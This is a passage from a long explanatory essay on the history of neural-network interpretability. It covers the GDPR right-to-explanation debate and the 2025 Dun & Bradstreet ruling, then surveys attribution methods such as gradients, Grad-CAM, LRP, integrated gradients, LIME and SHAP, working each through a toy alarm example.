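It was unclear whether people could ever extract such knowledge. Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Columbia University, compared the task to "explaining Shakespeare to a dog". Yet in 2009 he and Michael Schmidt had introduced Eureqa, a program that combined simple mathematical operations by trial and error until the resulting formula fitted the data. It rediscovered laws of Newtonian physics from the motion of pendulums, a much easier subject than the breast. Lipson said that its models usually had about a dozen adjustable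 numbers, compared with millions in a neural network.

### Do people have a right to an explanation?

The moral argument for understanding networks is that whoever makes a decision that can do serious harm, such as refusing someone a loan, owes that person the reasons for it, because people can contest a decision only if they know why it was made. Nobody can give those reasons if nobody understands the network that produced the decision.

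In April 2016 the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and scholars began to argue over whether it made this moral claim law. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, said that in effect it did. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where companies may make such decisions, Articles 13 and 14 require them to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Goodman and Flaxman reasoned that this must at least include how the inputs relate to the prediction, such as whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to an applicant from a minority. They saw little hope of explaining a deep network's weights in this way.

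They also simulated how a lender might discriminate without meaning to. In the simulation, 95% of applicants repay their loans, whatever their race. A cautious lender estimates each applicant's chance of repaying from a sample of 500 people, and lends only if the lower end of the margin of error is above 90%. Estimates for smaller groups have wider margins of error, so when non-white people make up less than 30% of the sample, the lender refuses all of them and accepts every white applicant. The example is a good warning about unfair models but weaker evidence for a right to explanation, because anyone could find the unfairness by counting the loans in each group, without knowing how the lender decided.

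Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), answered that the regulation contained only a limited "right to be informed". They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining one decision. A credit agency can describe the types of data it uses and the purpose of the score before it scores anyone, but it can explain how one customer's data led to her score only afterwards. Only recital 71 mentions an explanation of "the decision reached", and recitals, which introduce a law, are not binding. An earlier draft had contained a right to such an explanation, and legislators appear to have left it out deliberately.

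Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, disagreed with both camps. They wrote that no single provision is called a "right to explanation", but that the right is not illusory. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, doubted that this right was the proper remedy, and asked in their subtitle whether people needed a "right to better decisions".

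### What the law now requires

The EU's highest court gave its answer in the case of a customer known as CK. An Austrian phone operator had refused her a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. But the score that the agency disclosed to her indicated very good credit. The agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and claimed that anything further was a trade secret.

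In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judges found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15 of the GDPR, which lets people request the same "meaningful information". The right covers both how the automated process works and the result in the person's own case. The judges interpreted the article with the help of recital 71, the passage that Wachter and colleagues had set aside as non-binding. They also decided several practical matters:

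- The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which data it used and how.
- Handing over a complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed account of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.
- The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it.
- If the company believes that the information includes trade secrets, it must show them to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. A country may not exclude trade secrets from the right altogether.

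Such rulings also bind other national courts that face a similar question, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Credit agencies cannot easily avoid the rules on automated decisions by leaving the final decision to their customers. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the same court held in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract.

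The most important paragraph for researchers who hoped the law would force companies to open the black box describes an easier option. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) had proposed such explanations because they avoid describing a system's internal logic. A company can produce them by changing the inputs and watching the output. As Networks A and B show, the same "what if" statement can be true of systems that work quite differently. It may help someone contest a decision or get a better one next time, but it reveals little about the principles the company "actually applied".

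People can also use an interpretable model to learn how to raise their score without becoming more likely to repay. Lipton gives the example of FICO, an American credit-scoring company that uses a simple type of model partly because people can interpret it. Borrowers can raise their FICO scores by regularly asking for higher credit limits while spending the same as before.

CK's case supports the moral argument in one respect. The explanation she received was simple and sounded reasonable, but it did not match the refusal. She could tell something was wrong only because she knew the outcome. In 2016, Lipton had asked how anyone could prove such an explanation "correct and not merely appeasing", and a right to receive explanations does not by itself provide a way to check them.

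Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 adds another right, to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The right covers most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list, which includes assessing people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). It applies when a decision significantly affects people in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or basic rights, and only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions a person makes based on a system's output.

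It is uncertain when people can start to use this right. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and most of the Act has applied since then. But an amendment postponed the rules that classify and govern listed high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the amendment to 27 July. The amendment does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, but the article depends on a system being classified as high-risk. As of December 2026, the right people can rely on is the one under the GDPR.

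### Failures that nobody predicted

Engineers had their own reason to want explanations. Dhruv Batra of Virginia Tech told Nautilus that if you don't know how a system works, you don't know how it will fail. His group studied a network that answered questions about pictures and could look at only a small patch at a time. When asked whether a window had drapes, the network looked at the bottom of the picture instead of looking for a window, and stopped if it found a bed. Windows with drapes were presumably often in bedrooms in the training pictures. The network answered about as accurately as the best humans, so its score did not reveal that it relied on beds. Someone who knows this can predict that the network will have trouble with bedrooms whose windows are bare.

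An earlier example comes from hardware. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used software to design an electronic circuit that could tell two tones apart. After the software had rearranged the components thousands of times, the circuit worked almost perfectly. Some of its parts had no connection to the rest, yet the circuit stopped working if he removed them. Thompson found that it relied on slight electromagnetic interference between neighbouring components. When he copied the layout to another batch of components, or when the temperature changed, it failed completely.

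The argument's main premise is that nobody can test a complex system in every situation it will meet. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) agree in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, and add that people may not even recognise every bad output. The other premise is that a person who knows the mechanism can work out which untested situations are dangerous. The conclusion is that if nobody understands the system, some failures will come as a surprise, as when Pomerleau's vehicle swerved at the bridge.

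Thompson's circuit supports the conclusion less clearly than it seems to. An engineer who didn't know about the interference could have found the fault by warming the room. Testing under varied conditions catches many failures, and understanding is most useful for choosing those conditions. Understanding doesn't ensure that people will foresee failures, since programmers understand ordinary software fairly well and it still fails in ways they didn't expect.

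Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton, noted that a network trained to process formal text such as Wikipedia could fail completely on Twitter. Language models now handle both, largely because engineers trained them on far more varied text, which did not require understanding the older networks. Arora was also concerned that when a task involves many decisions, as driving does, it is hard to discover which of them caused a failure. More data does not solve that problem as easily.

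### Brains, weather and medicines

The strongest opposition came from people who thought it unreasonable to demand that networks be understood. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Irvine, told Castelvecchi that scientists should not be too fussy about black boxes, because they trust their own brains all the time with no idea how brains work. If people had to understand how a brain works before trusting it, they could not trust a doctor or a driver.

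This refutes the claim that trust always requires understanding, but it doesn't show that networks have earned the same trust as people. Drivers and doctors take tests, and people have long experience of the mistakes that other people make. Lipton says that it matters which cases a model gets wrong, as well as how many. People lose nothing by handing over control to a model that errs only where they also err, but they may always gain by supervising one that errs on cases they find easy, such as the school buses that AlexNet labelled "ostrich".

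Baldi's comparison also raises the question of whether people's explanations describe how they actually reached their decisions. Lipton cites evidence that admissions officers' talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination. A network that learned to explain its decisions as people do might also learn to produce misleading explanations.

Stéphane Mallat, an applied mathematician at the École Polytechnique in Paris, raised a different objection, that some knowledge cannot be put into words. Doctors can give some reasons for a diagnosis, but Mallat argued that becoming a good doctor takes two decades of training because some of the knowledge is not in books. Other researchers in Castelvecchi's feature suggested that things like the weather or the stock market may have no short description. If they are right, any account simple enough to read will leave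 out part of what makes a network accurate.

It seems likely that a network's knowledge can't be put into words completely. But doctors' inability to put their own knowledge into words doesn't prove that nobody could, and a partial account may be enough for some purposes. Pomerleau could explain why his vehicle swerved by pointing to the grass, without describing what every weight did. Experiments were needed to find out how much of a network's knowledge can be put into words, and in 2016 there were few of them.

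Researchers formally debated the question in December 2017 at NIPS, a major machine learning conference. Caruana and Patrice Simard argued that machine learning needs interpretability, while Yann LeCun and Kilian Weinberger argued that it does not. LeCun's side held that people need reliable performance from most systems, and that careful testing can establish it. Lipton had written earlier, in a blog post that Nautilus quotes, that researchers who work with enormous datasets could "place faith in empirical success". Limiting models to what people can follow might prevent them from using more information than any human could take in.

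Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defended this position in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. London argued that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce and verify it. Demanding explanations from machines, in his view, would hold them to a standard that much of medicine does not meet.

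The comparison is a good one, but drug trials set a higher standard than machine learning usually meets. Researchers test a drug by giving it to some patients and not to others, and comparing the results. The usual test of a model only checks its predictions against existing records, and the asthma model would have passed. The Pittsburgh doctors found its error by reading one line, whereas a trial equivalent to a drug trial would have let the model decide where some patients were treated. With the invented numbers above, sending 100 asthma patients home would cause about 15 additional deaths, unless the researchers noticed and stopped early.

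A successful trial in one hospital also proves less about a model than about a drug. Aspirin is the same substance in every hospital, but the pattern in the pneumonia records depended on one hospital's policy, so a model that does well there may do badly in a hospital that treats asthma patients differently. London's argument still works for a model that has passed a real trial in the setting where people will use it. It does not answer Innocente, who wants to know what the difference is, or CK, who wants to contest a decision about herself.

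### Several meanings of one word

By this time researchers were using the word "interpretable" loosely. Nautilus reports that when a panel at a 2016 workshop tried to define it, each panellist gave a different definition. The panellists then seemed to agree that an interpretable model must be simple, but that agreement broke down when someone asked them to define "simple".

Lipton examined what researchers had meant by "interpretability" and separated models that people can understand directly from explanations added afterwards. A model can be directly understandable in three ways. A person might be able to work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time, each of its parts might have a meaning that someone can put into words, or there might be a proof that training will arrive at a single best solution. A model can have one of these properties without the others, as the examples in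 this table show.

| Model | A person can work through it | Each part has a meaning | Training provably finds one solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | Yes | Yes | No |
| Linear model with thousands of anonymous inputs | No | No | Yes |
| Large neural network | No | No | No |

Lipton disagreed with the many authors who took for granted that linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, are easier to interpret than networks. With enough inputs, nobody can keep a linear model in mind, and a small network may be easier to follow than a huge decision tree. The weights can also be misleading. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity, presumably because the people most at risk are also the most likely to get vaccinated.

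Explanations added afterwards include captions in words, pictures of what a network has learned, saliency maps and lists of similar past cases. Lipton thought they could be useful, and they do not require giving up an accurate model. But he warned that a program trained to produce explanations people like may learn to produce plausible but misleading ones. He asked authors to say what they meant by interpretability and to show that their method achieved it.

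His distinctions make much of the disagreement in these years easier to follow. People were arguing about different kinds of understanding, and an argument for one kind doesn't necessarily support another. The Pittsburgh doctors needed to see the parts of a model, CK needed an account of one result, and Baldi objected to a demand to understand the entire mechanism.

### When an explanation is needed, and how to test one

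Doshi-Velez and Kim thought an explanation of a system's decisions unnecessary if mistakes have no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem and tested the system in practice thoroughly enough to trust it. Their examples were systems for selecting advertisements, sorting letters by postal code and preventing aircraft collisions.

They argued that the need arises when the task given to the machine is incomplete, meaning that it leaves out something people care about. They contrasted this with uncertainty, which can be measured. A radar operator who is unsure where a missile is can calculate how unsure, but no such calculation reveals that a model has been given the wrong goal. The pneumonia model is a good example, because its task was to predict what happened to patients under the hospital's existing policy, while the doctors needed to know what would happen to them at home.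 Data from more patients would have made the predictions more precise, but they would still have been predictions about patients treated under that policy.

They listed other gaps of this kind. Nobody can write down in advance everything that would count as scientific knowledge, every situation in which a car might crash or every form of unfair treatment. Goals such as privacy and accuracy sometimes conflict, and people have to decide each case. An explanation is one way to make the gap visible. People may not need one if they can close the gap by stating the missing goal precisely, as privacy researchers had begun to do.

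Doshi-Velez and Kim also complained that researchers judged explanations on the principle of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three types of test, which differ in cost and in how directly they measure usefulness:

- **Real users and real tasks.** Doctors diagnose patients with the help of an explanation, and researchers measure whether they make fewer errors. The comparison should include explanations written by other people.
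- **Ordinary people and simplified tasks.** Participants see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Or they say what would have to change for the model to give a different answer.
- **No people at all.** Researchers measure something that stands in for clarity, such as the depth of a decision tree. This is the cheapest test, and it makes sense only if earlier experiments with people have shown that the measure matters.

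Asking people to predict a model's output comes closest to testing whether they understand it, although someone who mistook Network A for Network B would pass on familiar inputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to build shared collections of real tasks, such as medical cases and disputed loans, with experts available to attempt them. They expected these collections to be harder to build than ordinary datasets. They also suspected that different tasks would need different explanations, since a doctor at a bedside has to understand one case quickly, while a scientist may have days to study patterns in a whole model.

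## 2013 to 2017: methods that explain one decision at a time

Rule extraction had not produced readable versions of whole deep networks, but a doctor treating one patient, or a customer who wants to contest a refusal, needs an explanation of only one output. Between 2013 and 2017, researchers developed several methods for this narrower task. Most are attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to one output. The parts are words in a text and pixels or patches in a photograph, where the scores form a saliency map.

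"Contributed" is less clear than it sounds. Consider the function

f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2)

which adds its inputs but never exceeds 1. For inputs of 0 or 1, it works like a fire alarm with two smoke detectors that sounds if at least one of them detects smoke. Suppose both do, so the input is (1, 1) and the output is 1. Without smoke, at (0, 0), the output would be 0. But if either detector had failed, the alarm would still have sounded. Depending on the method, each detector gets a score of 0, 1/2 or something in between.

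### Gradients and small changes

The simplest method comes from the paper in which Simonyan and colleagues generated preferred images of geese and dumbbells. They started from a linear model, where a category's score for an image I is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, S(I) = w·I + b. The larger a pixel's weight, positive or negative, the more that pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but for images very close to a given image I₀ its score behaves almost as if it were:

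S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

Here w is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. Backpropagation computes all of w in a single backward pass. The saliency map shows the absolute value of each pixel's gradient or, for a colour picture, the largest absolute value across the pixel's three colour channels.

Simonyan and colleagues entered the 2013 ImageNet contest for locating objects, using these maps and a program that separated objects from their background by colour. Their error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but their network had been trained only on labels, which did not give the objects' positions. The maps therefore clearly contained some information about where the objects were.

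Still, a gradient describes how the score would change if the image changed slightly. Someone constructing an adversarial example needs to know that, but the pixels with large gradients need not be the reason for the current score. In the alarm example, the sum is 2, and slightly reducing either input leaves it well above 1. Both gradients are therefore 0 and the map is blank, although the two detectors are the only reason the alarm is sounding.

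Pixel gradients have another weakness. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" can look nearly the same. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, dealt with this by taking gradients at a layer near the output. In a convolutional network, the neurons that share a set of weights form a feature map, a coarse grid showing where in the picture one pattern occurs. In the last convolutional layer the patterns may be parts of objects, and the grid still preserves their positions. For a category with score y and feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on, Grad-CAM computes

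α_k = the average of ∂y/∂A_k(i, j) over all positions (i, j)

map(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j))

The number α_k measures how strongly pattern k counts towards the category. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α_k for "cat" is 0.5 for whiskers and −0.2 for wheels. Where the whisker activation is 3 and the wheel activation is 0, the map's value is 1.5. Where the whisker activation is 0 and the wheel activation is 4, the sum is −0.8, which the method replaces with 0. For VGG-16, a popular image network of the time, the map is a grid of 14 by 14 values, which software enlarges and lays over the photograph.

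Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 online workers maps for photographs that contained two kinds of object, and asked which kind each map showed. The workers were right 44% of the time with maps from guided backpropagation, an earlier pixel-level method, and 61% of the time when the researchers multiplied those maps by Grad-CAM's.

In another test, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog until VGG-16 was more than 99.99% confident that it showed an airliner. The Grad-CAM maps for "cat" and "dog" still marked the right animals. The researchers took this as a sign that Grad-CAM was robust. But the map for "dog" looked sensible even though the network gave "dog" almost no probability, so a sensible map is poor evidence of what decided the network's answer.

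Averaging gradients does not help in the alarm example. If x1 and x2 were the activations at two positions of one feature map, α would be 0 and the heatmap would again be blank.

### Tracing the output back to the inputs

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treated the output as an amount to divide among the pixels. Their method starts with the output, whose "relevance" is simply its value, and passes this amount back one layer at a time. The total must stay the same in every layer, so the pixels' scores add up to the output. The basic formula is

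R_i = Σ_k R_k × (a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk)

where a_i is the activation of neuron i, w_ik is its weight to neuron k in the next layer, and R_k is the relevance of neuron k. If neuron i supplied 30% of the weighted sum that reached neuron k, it receives 30% of neuron k's relevance. A neuron that pulled against the total receives a negative share.

Network A from the first section computes the alarm function if its last weight is −1 instead of −2. It then has h1 = max(0, x1 + x2), h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) and y = h1 − h2. For the input (1, 1), h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so the output is 1. h1 contributes 2 to the output and h2 contributes −1, and these contributions are their relevances. Each hidden neuron passes half of its relevance to each input, so x1 gets 1 from h1 and −1/2 from h2, for a total of 1/2. The same calculation gives 1/2 for x2.

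But another network gives the same outputs for all non-negative inputs. It has a single hidden neuron, h = max(0, 1 − x1 − x2), and its output is y = 1 − h. At (1, 1), h is 0, so the output of 1 comes entirely from the constant. The basic formula would divide zero by zero here, a problem that Bach and colleagues pointed out. One of their remedies adds a small number to the denominator, which gives both inputs a value of 0.

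The score also depends on the version of relevance propagation, because Bach and colleagues defined the method as a set of constraints that more than one formula can satisfy. If the constants in the networks also receive their share of relevance, the inputs get 0 in both networks. That agrees with *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), which showed that relevance propagation can reduce to the gradient times the input when the neurons' functions are made of straight-line pieces, such as max(0, sum). *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) proposed a related method, DeepLIFT, which traces how far each neuron's activation differs from its value for a reference input, so it can assign credit even where the gradient is zero.

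Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, objected to methods whose scores depend on how a network carries out a function. They had looked for an experiment that would show which attribution method was best, and found none that could separate a bad method from a badly behaved model or from the side effects of altering the input. So they wrote down requirements instead. Two of them were:

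- **Sensitivity.** If an input differs from a baseline in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a score other than zero.
- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same scores.

Gradients fail on sensitivity because of flat regions like the one in the alarm, and relevance propagation and DeepLIFT fail on invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, integrated gradients, meets both requirements. It starts from a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x, adding up the gradients on the way:

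IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i at the point x′ + t(x − x′) dt

For a photograph, this is like fading the picture in from black and recording how each pixel affects the network's output at each brightness. Usually, 20 to 300 steps are enough. A user can check the result by confirming that the pixels' scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the network's outputs for the photograph and the black image.

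In the alarm example, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs through the points (t, t), where the sum is 2t. The gradient for each input is 1 while t is below 1/2, because the sum is then below 1, and 0 after that. Its average along the line is therefore 1/2. Multiplying this by the change in each input, which is 1, gives each input a score of 1/2. The two scores add up to 1, as they should.

The scores depend heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is (1, 0), where the alarm is already sounding, the gradients along the whole line are 0 and so are both scores. If the baseline for photographs is black, every black pixel scores 0 because x_i − x′_i is 0, even when those pixels make up a black cat.

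Whether implementation invariance is desirable depends on what the user wants to know. A customer refused credit has no reason to care which of two equivalent networks the company uses. An invariant method is of little use to a researcher who wants to know how a network works, because it gives the same scores however the network reaches its outputs.

### Altering the input and watching the output

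All the methods so far need access to the network's weights and activations. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, needs only its outputs, so it also works for models that are not neural networks. Like TREPAN in the 1990s, it queries the model with invented cases and fits a simpler model to the answers. But where TREPAN tried to copy the whole network, LIME copies it only near one input. For a photograph, the procedure is as follows:

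1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many altered versions, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run every version through the model and record its score for the category in question.
4. Give each version a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
5. Find the weighted sum of patches, using no more than a set number of them, that best reproduces the recorded scores.

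If z is an altered version and z′ is a list of ones and zeros for the patches it keeps and loses, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

where D is the distance between the altered version and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. For text, the procedure removes words instead of patches. In 2016 it took about ten minutes to explain one output of Google's Inception image network.

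The alarm has four versions: both detectors kept, the first removed, the second removed, and both removed. The outputs are 1, 1, 1 and 0. If all four versions count equally, the best fit is g = 1/4 + z1/2 + z2/2, so each detector scores 1/2. If a version with one detector removed counts a quarter as much as the original, and the version with both removed counts a sixteenth as much, each detector's score falls to 1/5. As σ shrinks further, the score approaches 0. Users have to choose σ, and the theory does not determine the right value.

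Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough that they knew which words each model used, at most ten per text. LIME found more than 90% of those words. The researchers also warned that possibly no weighted sum will fit a model whose output changes abruptly near the input. Sundararajan and colleagues raised a broader problem, that the score for an altered photograph may drop simply because the network saw nothing like it in training.

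In the fit with equal weights, g gives 1.25 for the very input that it should explain, where the true output is 1. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected to such mismatches. They showed that LIME, DeepLIFT, relevance propagation and three older methods all produce explanations of the same form, a constant plus a score for each part that is present. They then proved that only one set of scores of this form meets three conditions:

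- **Local accuracy.** The constant and the scores add up to the model's output for the input in question.
- **Missingness.** A part that is absent scores 0.
- **Consistency.** If a model changes so that a part adds at least as much as before, whatever else is present, that part's score must not fall.

These scores are Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members. Lundberg and Lee illustrated them with three men who win a dollar for every question that the best of them answers correctly. The first man gets 5 right, the second 4 and the third none, so they win $5. Each man's share is the amount he adds to the winnings when he joins the group, averaged over every order in which the three could join. The second man adds $4 if he joins before the first and nothing if he joins after him, so his share is $2. The first man receives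 $3 and the third receives nothing.

The general formula for the score of part i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × (f(S with i) − f(S))

where M is the number of parts, S runs over all groups that do not include i, and |S| is the size of the group. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. In the alarm example there are two orders. A detector that comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and one that comes second adds nothing, so each scores (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2.

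With 20 parts there are more than a million groups, so users normally have to estimate the values from a sample. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's procedure produces Shapley values if the altered versions have particular weights. A version that keeps s of the M parts gets the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s parts from M. The weight is infinite when all or none of the parts are present, which forces the fitted sum to match the model exactly in those two cases. They called the general approach SHAP and this version Kernel SHAP.

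The formula requires the model's output when some inputs are missing, but most models need a value for every input. SHAP defines this output as the model's average output over cases that share the known values. Suppose a model's output is simply x1, and in the data x2 always equals x1, with both 0 in half of the cases and 1 in the rest. For the input (1, 1), learning either x1 or x2 raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1. The two inputs split this increase equally, so each scores 1/4, although the model never uses x2. A common shortcut treats the inputs as independent and fills in missing values from other cases. This gives x2 the correct score of 0, but it requires running the model on combinations such as (0, 1), which never occur in the data.

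Lundberg and Lee also asked 52 people to divide the three men's winnings, and 30 people to explain a sickness score based on fever and cough. The answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods. Since the participants knew the rules, their answers are better evidence than people's opinions of an explanation of a network they don't understand. But they mainly show that Shapley values match people's sense of how to share credit.

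### Why the answers differ

| Method | What it needs | Question it answers | Scores in the alarm example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | Gradients at the input | Which inputs would affect the output most if they changed slightly? | 0 and 0 |
| Grad-CAM | Activations and gradients of a convolutional layer | Where are the patterns that count towards this category? | Blank map |
| Relevance propagation | All weights and activations | How does the output divide up when traced back through this network? | 0 or 1/2 each |
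| Integrated gradients | Gradients at many points, and a baseline | How does the change from the baseline divide up if all inputs change together? | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| LIME | Outputs for altered inputs | Which weighted sum best imitates the model nearby? | Between 0 and 1/2 each |
| SHAP | Outputs for altered inputs, and values for missing parts | How much does each part add on average, over all orders? | 1/2 and 1/2 |

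The gradient for one detector is 0 because it is measured while the other detector is still at 1 and the alarm is already sounding. Removing one detector gives 0 for the same reason. Integrated gradients and SHAP also measure each detector's effect when the other is low or absent, where it does make a difference.

An engineer who wants to know whether one broken detector would have silenced the alarm needs the score of 0, while someone dividing the credit for the warning needs 1/2. Confusing the two questions leads to errors. The alarm can still depend on a detector that scores 0, and removing a detector that scores 1/2 does not necessarily halve the output.

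Integrated gradients and SHAP do not always agree. Suppose the second detector's reading is 3. The sum reaches 1 a quarter of the way from (0, 0) to the input (1, 3), so integrated gradients gives x1 a score of 1 × 1/4 = 1/4 and x2 a score of 3 × 1/4 = 3/4. Shapley values are still 1/2 each, because either reading alone is enough. Sundararajan and colleagues give a more extreme example, the function min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), where integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1 and Shapley values again split it equally. They called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

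The scores also don't show how the inputs work together. The product x1·x2 equals 1 only if both inputs are 1, like an alarm that sounds only when both detectors are triggered. At (1, 1), integrated gradients and SHAP give each input 1/2 for this function too, and also for the average (x1 + x2)/2, so three different rules get the same explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that integrated gradients did not address interactions between inputs or the logic of the network.

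This matters for the "what if" explanations that the judges suggested in the 2025 credit case. If two facts about a customer were each enough for a refusal, she would correctly learn that changing either one alone makes no difference, but not that both counted against her. She could learn that from an attribution method that gave each fact half the weight, but she still wouldn't know that she has to change both.

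### What people found with these methods

The best-known demonstration of LIME used a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues made bad on purpose. They trained it to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

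They showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight answers were right. In the other two, the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which marked the patches that most influenced each answer.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
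|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but some of it may come from looking at the photographs a second time, because every student answered first without explanations and then with them. The experiment also used a fault that patches of an image can reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", which no selection of patches could explain because the tint covers the whole image.

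The researchers used LIME to find a fault that nobody had planted in a popular collection of messages from online discussion groups. A classifier that separated messages about atheism from messages about Christianity was 94.0% accurate on test messages, but it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The researchers removed many such words and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy on websites about the two subjects rose from 57.3% to 69.0%, but its accuracy on test messages fell to 88.6%, so a comparison on test messages alone would have favoured the original classifier.

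Relevance propagation exposed a similar fault in a well-known set of 9,963 photographs. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older technique that summarises many small patches of a picture in one long list of numbers. The two recognised horses almost equally well, scoring 81.6% and 80.5%. The deep network's relevance lay on the horse, but most of the Fisher vector classifier's lay on a copyright tag in the bottom left corner.

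Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, reported that about a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which nobody had noticed. They checked the explanation by changing the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" but hardly affected the deep network's. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". This experiment is much stronger evidence than the saliency map, which had only suggested where to look. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

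People cannot inspect thousands of maps one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote software that groups similar maps, leaving a person only a few groups to review. The horse photographs fell into four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. The software also found a shortcut in the deep network that people had missed when looking through its maps. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the edges of the others. Aeroplane photographs mostly had plain blue edges, and the network had learned to use the padding as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected its output.

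Other methods led researchers to repair their networks. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses with pictures from an image search, and Grad-CAM showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When the researchers added more female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures, accuracy on new pictures rose from 82% to 90%. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts how molecules behave, and found that atoms with different neighbours received identical scores because a flaw in the network's design prevented it from taking the neighbours into account.

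In all these cases, people already knew that the answer should not depend on snow, a copyright tag or a hairstyle, as the Pittsburgh doctors knew that asthma is dangerous. A scientist who hopes to learn something new from a network has no such knowledge to check it against. A map that highlights part of a mammogram shows where to look, but not which property of the tissue mattered or whether that property is related to cancer.

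Attribution is still an established approach, although some saliency methods have failed basic tests since 2018. Barez and colleagues list it in their 2026 survey as one of five groups of methods for studying networks. They also see the arguments about saliency maps returning in debates over language models, where the weights that attention heads give to each token look like an explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues had already warned in 2017 against reading attention this way, because an input can also influence the output by other routes.

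## Two other proposals: models readable by design, and a theory of learning

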